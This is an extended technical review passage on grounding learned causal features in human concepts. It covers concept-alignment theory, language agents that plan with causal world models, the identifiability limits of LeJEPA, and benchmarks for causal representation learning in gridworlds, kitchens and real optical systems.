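In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Fokkema and colleagues focus the abstract on spurious correlations. They report there that the learned concepts are often more accurate than those of other bottleneck models, even when concepts are strongly correlated.

The most relevant experiment changes the correlation between the variables from 0.5 in the training data to 0 in the test data. The alignment method predicted both the concepts and the final answer more accurately than the bottleneck models, as long as λ wasn't too large. This is the right kind of test for the door and the room, but a mild one, because two yes/no concepts with a correlation of 0.5 agree in about two thirds of cases, and 95% agreement takes a correlation of about 0.99.

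The experiment also skips the encoder, simulating the "learned" variables directly from the concepts, with no pixels and no agent. The bottleneck models presumably received the same simulated variables, so the result is evidence for limiting each concept to one variable. It doesn't compare causal features with raw observations. In a separate simulation with 60 variables and 1,000 training labels, Fokkema and colleagues raised the correlation as far as 0.99 and found that the matching still worked well at high correlations if λ was well chosen. That is closer to the door example, although 1,000 labels is far more than 59.

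A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no direct test in an agent. Such a test would ground concepts from a few labels, once from pixels and once from causal features, and then change the correlation. The nearest recent work, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, changes the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise for robot policies. Its method had a higher average success rate than all baselines with the same inputs and lost much less performance under these changes. But the experiment measures whether the robot completes its task and has no concept labels or causal variables.

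The gridworld would be a good place to run the missing test. Both methods would get the same unlabelled frames from a competent policy and the same 20, 59 or 300 labels, and the test frames would set the door and the agent's position independently. Until someone runs it, the best guess for the label count is based on feature quality. ACF's variables in DoorKey had an average R² of 0.57, between the 0.31 and 0.79 of the two encoders on the action-sparsity data. A budget of a hundred labels or more therefore seems safer than 20. At five seconds each, a hundred labels take less than ten minutes.

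## How well does an agent plan when its causal features are put into words?

Once a few labelled images have linked the latent variables to names, a short program can write their values as sentences, and a language model can use the sentences to plan. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) describes such a system. In a gridworld, the system correctly predicted the state after eight actions 75.8% of the time, against 0.5% for a language model alone. But that language model was small and had never trained on the environment, so much of the gap may be unrelated to causal structure.

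### From an image to a sentence

This gridworld is an 8×8 grid with cars, traffic lights and boulders. A car facing a green light moves forward one cell per step unless something blocks it, so switching a light changes where the car will be later. Suppose the agent switches a cyan light. Gkountouras and colleagues use this example to show how the system predicts the result:

1. An autoencoder compresses the current image. A second, invertible network turns the result into latent variables that should each follow one causal variable.
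2. A pretrained text encoder turns the sentence "You changed the state of the cyan traffic light" into a vector, which a small trained network adapts to the task.
3. A transition model, taken from BISCUIT, uses this vector to estimate which latent variables the action touches and to predict their next values.
4. The causal mapper converts the predicted latent variables into named quantities, such as the light's colour and the red car's position.
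5. Fixed rules turn these into text, beginning "The cyan traffic light is showing a green signal".

To predict further ahead, the system feeds the predicted latent variables back into step 3 with the next action, without generating the images in between.

Only the mapper needs concept labels. The rest of the system learns from pairs of images and a sentence describing the action that came between them. The sentence provides mild supervision because it names the object the action affects. An engineer could probably use these sentences to name some variables without labels, just as the toggle action helps identify which variable represents the door.

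### How the mapper names the variables

The mapper works in two stages. First, a single network predicts every causal variable from each latent variable separately. If the predictions for a causal variable correlate above 0.1 with its true values, the mapper treats the latent variable as relevant to that causal variable. Then a separate network for each causal variable learns to convert its relevant latent variables into a value. The engineer must specify in advance whether that value is a category, a number or an angle.

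Gkountouras and colleagues trained the mapper on "a small set of annotated images", but they don't say how many, even in the appendix that describes the mapper. The omission is frustrating because labeling images is the main work required to name the variables.

The threshold of 0.1 suggests that the set of labelled images may not have been tiny. With 100 images, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so several of the gridworld's 40 latent variables could pass the threshold by chance. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so few would pass by chance.

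A low threshold also weakens the protection against spurious correlations that the alignment map gets from allowing each concept only one variable. In the earlier door example, this mapper would keep both the door and room variables, since they are strongly correlated, and its second network could rely on either. Such correlations are probably weaker here than they would be under a competent policy, because the data came from random valid actions.

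### Predicting and planning

The second test environment is a simulated kitchen like the one in the BISCUIT experiments. The robot can operate a microwave, stoves, a toaster and a cabinet, and can move an egg and a plate.

The system plans by searching a tree of possible actions. A language model, LLaMA 3 8B, scores each action using the probability it assigns to the action in the current state and the probability it assigns to labelling the action "good". The causal world model predicts where each action leads. Gkountouras and colleagues then run the finished plan in the real simulator to see whether it reaches the goal. In the comparison system, LLaMA 3 also predicts the next state. Its prompt describes the environment and its rules, the current state and the action, and includes two worked examples.

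| Environment and steps | Correct predictions: causal model | Correct predictions: LLaMA 3 | Successful plans: causal model | Successful plans: LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 2 | 92.2% | 22.0% | 95% | 20% |
| Gridworld, 4 | 82.9% | 8.5% | 73% | 11% |
| Gridworld, 6 | 79.7% | 4.5% | 46% | 8% |
| Gridworld, 8 | 75.8% | 0.5% | 42% | 6% |
| Kitchen, 2 | 68.0% | 28.5% | 58% | 25% |
| Kitchen, 4 | 63.0% | 11.0% | 44% | 11% |

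The causal model's predictions remain accurate over several steps. In the gridworld, 95.4% of single-step predictions are correct. If every step had the same independent chance of error, only 69% would be correct after eight steps, so the errors seem to be concentrated in certain episodes.

The scoring is somewhat lenient. It ignores the boulder's position, because a boulder moves in a random direction, and it counts a kitchen object as correctly placed if it is in the right general area, such as on the counter. This seems reasonable for testing whether the model has learned what actions do, but the agent can't rely on the sentence about the boulder.

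Planning success in the gridworld falls much faster than prediction accuracy, and I think the search may be the reason. The planner has only four actions there, switching one of three lights or waiting, so there are 65,536 possible sequences of eight actions. A program could try them all in the causal model and compare each outcome with the goal. Gkountouras and colleagues chose not to score plans by how much of the goal they had reached, so that the method would also suit tasks without clear subgoals. LLaMA 3's judgement guided the search instead.

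### A small language model from 2024

Gkountouras and colleagues used a compressed version of LLaMA 3 8B, a model released in 2024. The gridworld's rules fit in a paragraph, so a current model that can reason at length before answering would probably predict eight steps correctly far more than 0.5% of the time. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with such a model.

Gkountouras and colleagues' world model learned from a million images of the environment, while LLaMA 3 was given a description and two examples. The baseline therefore doesn't isolate the effect of causal understanding, although they write that it does. Using a stronger language model would not remove this confound. The previous section's image results have the same problem, because the causal features there also came from far more data. A better comparison would be an ordinary world model trained on the same images,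 with the same mapper and the same rules for writing sentences. The experiment does show that a learned causal model can be accurate enough to plan with, and that a language model can use it through text.

### Picking up and putting down

In the kitchen, the causal model's accuracy depends heavily on the type of action. These figures are for single steps.

| Action | Causal model | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|
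| Switch an appliance on or off | 95.7% | 46.6% |
| Open or close something | 92.6% | 33.9% |
| Do nothing | 96.2% | 71.0% |
| Put an object down | 50.6% | 10.0% |
| Pick an object up | 43.1% | 69.2% |

For picking up objects, the language model alone is clearly better. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest two reasons why the causal model has trouble with moving objects. It treats an object's three coordinates as independent, although they change together when the robot moves the object. It also represents each intervention as either on or off, which suits a toaster better than an object's position. The researchers could have built in knowledge about three-dimensional positions, but they wanted to keep the method general.

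Another possible cause is that this model doesn't separate the movable objects, the egg and the plate, which BISCUIT also failed to separate in its own kitchen test. If so, the mapper can't fully repair the problem, because changing a mixed variable for the egg would also move the plate.

### A million images and a few labels

A system that needs few labels can still need a lot of data. The gridworld model learned from 10,000 recorded episodes of 100 steps each, and the autoencoder used another ten times as many images. This much data is easy to collect in a simulator, but a robot that takes one action every five seconds would need 58 days of continuous operation for the million steps alone.

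Gkountouras and colleagues also trained on small fractions of this data to test whether describing actions in text helps. BISCUIT normally receives the coordinates of the point the agent touches. The table compares coordinates, text and both together by the R² between the causal variables and their matched latent variables.

| Images | Coordinates | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
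| 5,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 7,000 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 15,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Text helped a little. Adding it to the coordinates raised R² by about 0.04 to 0.07 with 5,000 or 7,000 images, and text alone did best with 15,000. But text alone was slightly worse than coordinates with up to 7,000 images, so the paper's claim that text does at least as well is too strong. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

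The amount of data matters far more than the format. With 15,000 images, R² is at most 0.60, close to the 0.57 that ACF reached in DoorKey. All the prediction and planning results above come from the model trained on a million images, so they don't show how well an agent would plan with features of that quality.

Text has practical advantages that R² doesn't measure. A language model can propose an action in its own words, and the world model can accept it directly. To prepare the world model for varied wording, Gkountouras and colleagues used a program to generate descriptions such as "You skillfully moved the sleek, blue car to the right." A program can do this whenever it knows the action. At five seconds per sentence, a person would need almost 1,400 hours to write a million of them, which would cancel out the time saved on concept labels.

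### Later systems that start with named variables

Three systems from 2026 also reason about causes using named variables, but none learns the variables from pixels. *CausGround* (2026) plans household tasks from images. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains the behaviour of trained agents. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies language model agents that work with several tools or services, and calls its method CausalCompose.

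| System | Where the named variables come from | What it learns | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gkountouras and colleagues | Learned from images, then named with labels | How actions change each variable | Planning |
| *CausGround* | A given format, which a multimodal model fills in | When actions work and what they change | Planning |
| CausalXRL | Experts choose them and code computes them | Which variables affect which | Explanation |
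| CausalCompose | Records kept by each tool or service | Which parts of the system affect which | Planning |

In *CausGround*, a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, lists the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations, such as a cup inside a fridge. The system then learns what each action requires by trying it under varied conditions and keeping the conditions that consistently separate success from failure. It learns the action's effects by comparing the states before and after successful attempts. It plans by working backward from the goal. For example, if the milk has to go in the fridge and the fridge is shut, it finds that it must open the fridge first.

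In DoorKey, this procedure could learn that toggling the locked door opens it only when the agent holds the key. But it couldn't distinguish "the agent holds the key" from "the key is missing from the floor" if the two always occur together.

The tests used three Qwen3.5 models, which are much newer than LLaMA 3. On VirtualHome, a household simulator, *CausGround* raised average task success from 24.9% to 53.3%. On the longest tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model improved from 12% to 44%. So these newer models still lacked useful knowledge about what actions do in a particular environment, although larger models might have more of it. Another planning method, LookPlanGraph, also raised success without this causal knowledge. Averaged over short, medium and long tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded 33.3% of the time with neither method, 56.0% with LookPlanGraph and 62.7% with *CausGround*.

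On RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, the 27-billion-parameter model had a 27.9% success rate with or without *CausGround* when it had to write the whole plan at once. When the model could replan after each step, *CausGround* raised its success rate from 57.8% to 75.0%. Like return, task success is only indirect evidence of grounding.

### Explaining an agent with a causal graph

CausalXRL avoids the problem of reading images. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and fight. The game provides 27 features for each cell of a 16×16 map. Experts reduced these to counts that simple code computes exactly, such as the number of enemy barracks.

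For each ordered pair of counts, Zhang and colleagues fit a statistical model that estimates how much a change in the first affects the next change in the second, holding the other counts fixed. They draw an arrow if the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero. With twelve variables, this takes 132 models. Expert players of such games found the graphs useful for inspecting an agent's strategy.

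The method assumes that the list includes every variable that matters. If one is missing, the causal graph can be wrong even when the listed variables are named correctly. In the earlier driving example, if an expert listed brightness and traffic but forgot the time of day, the graph could show a false arrow between brightness and traffic.

### When the true causal graph isn't enough

Even a correct causal graph may not help a language model plan. Song and Cai tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, by giving an agent the true causal graph. It completed 42.5% of 134 tasks, just one task more than an agent with no world model (41.8%). CausalCompose, which also checks whether an action's requirements are met and compares the action's predicted result with the real one, completed 49.6%.

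In a customer-service test called τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% for the agent with the true graph, even though the graph stayed the same. Song and Cai describe such comparisons as diagnostic rather than precise rankings, but a gain of 30 percentage points from presentation alone is too large to dismiss. It suggests that the fixed sentences in Gkountouras and colleagues' system may also limit its planner, since they list every car, light and boulder without indicating which of them matter for the goal.

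## When do causally structured features fail to fix the grounding?

The low label counts in the earlier sections depend on the encoder having already separated the causal variables, on those variables not being too strongly correlated, and on each word corresponding to one of them. All three conditions can fail for a competent agent in a realistic environment. Even when they hold, the agent may act on something other than those variables.

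### A competent policy shows the encoder too little

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. LeJEPA, the method that DSReg builds on, learns from pairs of images taken close together in time. When the joint angles followed a Gaussian random process, the true angles explained the encoder's output with an R² of up to 0.95. When the images came from 10,000 episodes of a reinforcement learning agent, R² never exceeded 0.5. The arm and the rendering were the same, so the difference came from which states the data covered and how those states changed over time.

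The guarantee they tested is linear identifiability, meaning here that the learned vector equals Qz, where z holds the true variables and Q is a rotation or reflection. A linear probe can then read every true variable, but a concept may still lack its own coordinate in the learned vector, as in the rotated encoder. Klindt and colleagues prove that only Gaussian variables give this guarantee. The proof assumes that the variables are independent and evolve separately, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each new value is a function of the old one plus independent noise.

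Training favours features that change little between the two images, while keeping the features' overall distribution Gaussian. If a Gaussian variable has a correlation of ρ across pairs, a linear feature of it also has a correlation of ρ, a purely quadratic one has ρ², and a cubic one has ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a feature whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. The undistorted, purely linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, so training favours it.

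The agent's episodes break several assumptions. The angles aren't Gaussian, they wrap around at the joint limits, and one joint changes faster than the other. The difference in speed may cause much of the failure. Between images two frames apart, the first joint's angle has a correlation of 0.999 and the second's has 0.996. If the angles were Gaussian, a quadratic feature of the first joint's angle would have a correlation of 0.998, so training could favour it over the second joint's angle. That fits the results, in which a linear probe recovered the first joint's angle with an R² of 0.73 and the second's with 0.01.

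With images eight frames apart, the same probe scored 0.80 and 0.78. An engineer who has only a competent policy's data can therefore recover a good deal by choosing the spacing well, but needs some true angles to find out which spacing works.

Klindt and colleagues recommend training the encoder on exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. The engineer could collect those frames first, train the encoder on them, freeze it, and then train the policy. However, Klindt and colleagues got their Gaussian data by drawing the arm's angles directly and rendering them, which a real robot can't do, rather than by having an arm explore at random. In the gridworld, an agent walking at random would rarely carry the key to the door. And because the door is either open or shut, its state isn't Gaussian, so this theorem doesn't cover it, however well the agent explores.

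### Correlations above 0.07

Even perfectly separated variables are hard to match to words if they usually change together. The theorem by Fokkema and colleagues requires the correlation between any two learned variables to be at most 1/(14a), where a must be greater than 1. This keeps the limit below about 0.07, and getting close to it requires many more labelled examples. The table uses the earlier example with ten variables.

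| a | Largest correlation allowed | Labels required by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 240 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 2,500 |
| 1.1 | 0.065 | 160,000 |

The door and the room, coded as 0 and 1, have a correlation of about 0.9, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them with any number of labels. (The figure of 0.99 in an earlier section was for continuous variables split in half.)

The method may still work when the theorem's condition doesn't hold, as it did in the earlier simulations with correlations of up to 0.99, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the engineer then can't use the theorem to set λ and has to tune λ with extra labels.

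A preliminary result in the proof holds under stronger correlations, since it only requires that no variable be a linear combination of the others. In the same example, if one pair has a correlation of 0.9 and the rest are uncorrelated, this result guarantees a correct matching with roughly 500,000 labels. Matching is therefore possible in principle, though the simulations suggest that it needs far fewer labels. All of this assumes that the encoder has already separated the two variables, which strong correlation can make harder.

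Labels can't distinguish two features whose correlation is exactly 1. Suppose z₄ and z₇, measured in the same units, are equal in every frame. If z₄ fits the labels for "door open", then so do z₇ and 0.3z₄ + 0.7z₇. Each new label fits all of these equally well, so adding labels doesn't help. As the correlation approaches 1, the number of labels needed grows. The earlier figure of 59 random labels was for 95% agreement between door and room, and it rises to 299 at 99% agreement and 2,995 at 99.9%.

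As before, the remedy is to obtain frames in which the two features differ. If no action or event can make them differ, confusing them does no harm in that environment, but it may matter once the agent moves to another.

### Words that don't match the causal variables

Fokkema and colleagues assume that the concepts are the causal variables, apart from their order and units. Four of the twelve gridworld concepts, such as "can move right", don't meet this assumption because they follow from other variables. An extension in their appendix lets a concept depend on a block of learned variables. But each block can serve only one concept, so the agent's column couldn't be used for both "column" and "can move right".

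Several words can also describe one causal variable. The door can be locked, closed but unlocked, or open, so "locked" and "open" both describe the same variable. A one-to-one matching would assign that variable to one word and match the other to something unrelated. An engineer who notices both problems can manage them by grounding the door and the positions first, then computing the other concepts with a rule.

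Grounding features is harder when the right concept depends on the person. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a colour-blind observer, who can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that produced an image. Similarly, most people couldn't describe the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, and judge its ripeness by its redness instead. Marconato and colleagues therefore compare the machine's variables with the concepts of a particular person.

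In their simplest case, where a person's concepts H can change independently, a machine's variables M are aligned with them if

M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j)

where π assigns a concept to each variable, μ_j converts its value, and N_j is independent noise. Two conditions must hold:

- As long as the assigned concept stays fixed, M_j doesn't change, even if someone forcibly changes the other concepts.
- As the assigned concept increases, the average value of M_j always rises or always falls.

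A game illustrates when a person can safely name a machine's variable after a concept. The person has a knob for each concept and can see the machine's variables. If turning the "column" knob moves one variable steadily in one direction, and no other knob moves that variable, the person can safely name it "column".

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so a disentangled representation can still fail to meet the second. Here are three possible variables for the agent's column.

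| Agent's column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Shuffled | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Folded | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

All three variables depend only on the column, so they are disentangled. The shuffled variable keeps the information, but a person couldn't guess what a small increase in it means. The folded variable has the same value for columns 2 and 4.

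The usual guarantee in causal representation learning excludes the folded variable, because each conversion must be invertible. If a quantity varies continuously along a line, requiring the conversion to be continuous also excludes the shuffled variable, because an invertible continuous function of one number must either always rise or always fall. Shuffles remain possible for discrete variables such as grid columns and object types. Labels can undo a shuffle, but this generally requires labeling nearly every value at least once.

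Alignment can greatly reduce the supervision needed. For ℓ yes/no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching an arbitrarily scrambled representation could take up to 2^ℓ examples, while an aligned one needs about one intervention per concept. With twelve concepts, that is up to 4,096 examples compared with about 12 interventions. They also prove that aligned variables have no concept leakage.

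The definition also covers blocks of variables, such as an object's position in polar coordinates. Mixing variables within a block is acceptable if the person can anticipate how the block will change. Finding out whether they can would take a user study.

Concepts that cause one another raise a further problem. People know that heating metal can change its colour. Suppose a machine has accurate variables for temperature and colour but no link between them in its internal model. When it observes heated metal, both variables change correctly, but raising the temperature variable inside the model leaves the colour variable unchanged. The gridworld's bottleneck policy has the same weakness. If a person overwrites "door open", "can move right" keeps its old value because nothing connects the two. The policy then receives a combination that may never occur in the real grid.

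Marconato and colleagues don't think alignment has to be perfect. People often communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and only the concepts and values that come up need to match. Someone sorting apples may need the machine's "red" to be right but not its "blue". This is reasonable for a narrow task, but a supervisor watching for unusual failures can't easily say in advance which values will come up.

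The source of the labels also matters, because annotations from crowd workers or a language model may not reflect what the supervisor means by a word. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on such generic labels and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person who will use it. They found no existing measure of alignment that suits concepts that influence one another, so it is less clear how to check the result.

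### Features the policy doesn't rely on

Even if a world model has a correct, well-named variable for everything in the environment, the agent's behaviour may depend on something else. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three systems on simple tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, are agents that learn a world model together with a policy. The third, LeWorldModel, learns only to predict.

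They call a world model faithful if its latent vector determines the true state and if predicting the next latent vector gives the same result as encoding the next observation. To test the predictions, they ran each model forward without new observations and computed R² between the predicted latent vectors and those encoded from the actual observations.

On the cart and pole task, TD-MPC2 trained on the true state earned a reward of 878, and its predictions 30 steps ahead had an R² of 0.83. A version trained on single images plus the true velocities earned 865, but its R² was only 0.05. If someone translated the second agent's predictions for 30 steps ahead into sentences, most would probably be wrong, even though the agent performed well. For a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction accuracy were almost uncorrelated across tasks (−0.11).

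Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and value and propose actions, and planned using only the latent predictions. This worked as well as the full agent when the predictions were accurate. Reward dropped sharply for the image-trained pendulum and cart-pole models, because the removed parts had been compensating for bad predictions.

Probes would not have revealed this problem. One simulation added noise to otherwise perfect predictions. The agent's reward fell, but a probe on the encoded states kept an R² of 1 because the encoder was still correct. The same named variables could therefore give a supervisor reliable information about the present but unreliable predictions of the future.

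*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) shows that training in many different environments need not force an agent to use the causal variables. The paper considers a predictor that must stay accurate under every possible intervention on the hidden variables. The best predictor recovers those variables from the observation and then applies the true causal rule. But if any invertible function scrambles the recovered variables and the next layer unscrambles them, the output is the same in every environment. This generalizes the rotation argument from the first section. Robust behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent's variables are separate, let alone that they match human words.

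An engineer can force the agent to use the world model by planning only with its predictions, as LeWorldModel does. This greatly reduced performance in these experiments, where LeWorldModel scored 757 on the cart and pole from true states but only 151 from images. A concept bottleneck also forces the agent to use the concepts, and an intervention like the one in the Sokoban study can test whether an existing agent uses the concepts it represents.

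### Realistic images and unknown numbers of variables

Most of the successful results in the earlier sections come from simulators with simple graphics. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested several representative methods on a real optical experiment whose control settings served as the true causal variables. None recovered those variables consistently.

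Gamella and colleagues then replaced the real device with a simpler simulated version, and most methods still failed. Real light and sensors therefore can't fully explain the failures, which they describe as a reproducibility problem. Some methods also relied heavily on assumptions about how the variables produce the measurements, and the real device violated those assumptions.

Spurious correlations also persist in more realistic scenes. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) contains 100,000 pairs of photo-realistic indoor images and 2,632 pairs from real kitchen videos. Each pair shows a scene before and after an action, and the model has to name the action. On simulated images of single objects, an ordinary network named the action correctly for 96% of familiar combinations of action and object, but only 36% of new ones. A classifier could also identify the object from the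 network's action features with 87% accuracy. This suggests that the network was partly predicting the action from the object, which is the same kind of mistake the room detector makes.

Encouraging the network to represent each action as a change in few features raised its accuracy on new combinations to 47%. The standard deviations were 13 and 18 percentage points, so the improvement is uncertain. Models given the correct structure did substantially better than ordinary ones, but methods that had to discover it struggled. These results are a reason to keep pursuing causal structure, and perhaps to get some of it from a pretrained object detector instead of learning everything from actions.

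Newer benchmarks are larger and more varied. *CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested causal representation learning, classical causal discovery and vision-language models on 19 sets of 3D scenes. Performance fell significantly as the causal structure became more complex, unless the methods had prior knowledge of it. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides high-fidelity simulated scenes with the true value of every variable. Its robotics videos have 57 changing variables, compared with 18 in BISCUIT's kitchen, and *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses them as a test.

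A large number of variables isn't necessarily an obstacle. When the data met the theorem's assumptions and the encoder's design matched the way the data were generated, LeJEPA recovered 2,048 synthetic variables with an R² above 0.999. With 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.66, but training on larger batches raised it to 0.999.

In practice, the engineer also has to choose the size of the latent vector without knowing how many variables there are. When Klindt and colleagues tested encoders on data with eight true variables, those with fewer than eight outputs recovered about as many variables as they had outputs and represented the rest poorly. It is still an open question what determines which variables are recovered, so the door could be among the poorly represented ones, and adding labels would not recover it.

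Making the vector too large did little harm, and the spread of its values can reveal the true number. If λ_i is the variance of the learned vector along its i-th main direction, the effective number of dimensions is

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

For example, if a vector of twelve numbers varies equally in eight directions and not at all in the other four, PR is 8²/8 = 8. In the experiments, PR equalled the vector's size until that size exceeded the true number of variables, and was smaller than the size from then on. An engineer can therefore estimate the number of variables without labels by increasing the vector's size until PR falls below it.

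Natural photographs have no record of their true variables, so Klindt and colleagues instead tested whether linear probes could read nine factors that people had annotated. Average accuracy, with the presence and absence of each factor weighted equally, was 67.7% with LeJEPA's features, 65.6% with those of DINOv2, an encoder trained on far more images, and 55.5% with raw pixels. LeJEPA's lead is encouraging for the theory, but a supervisor would have little use for a "door open" indicator that was right only two thirds of the time.
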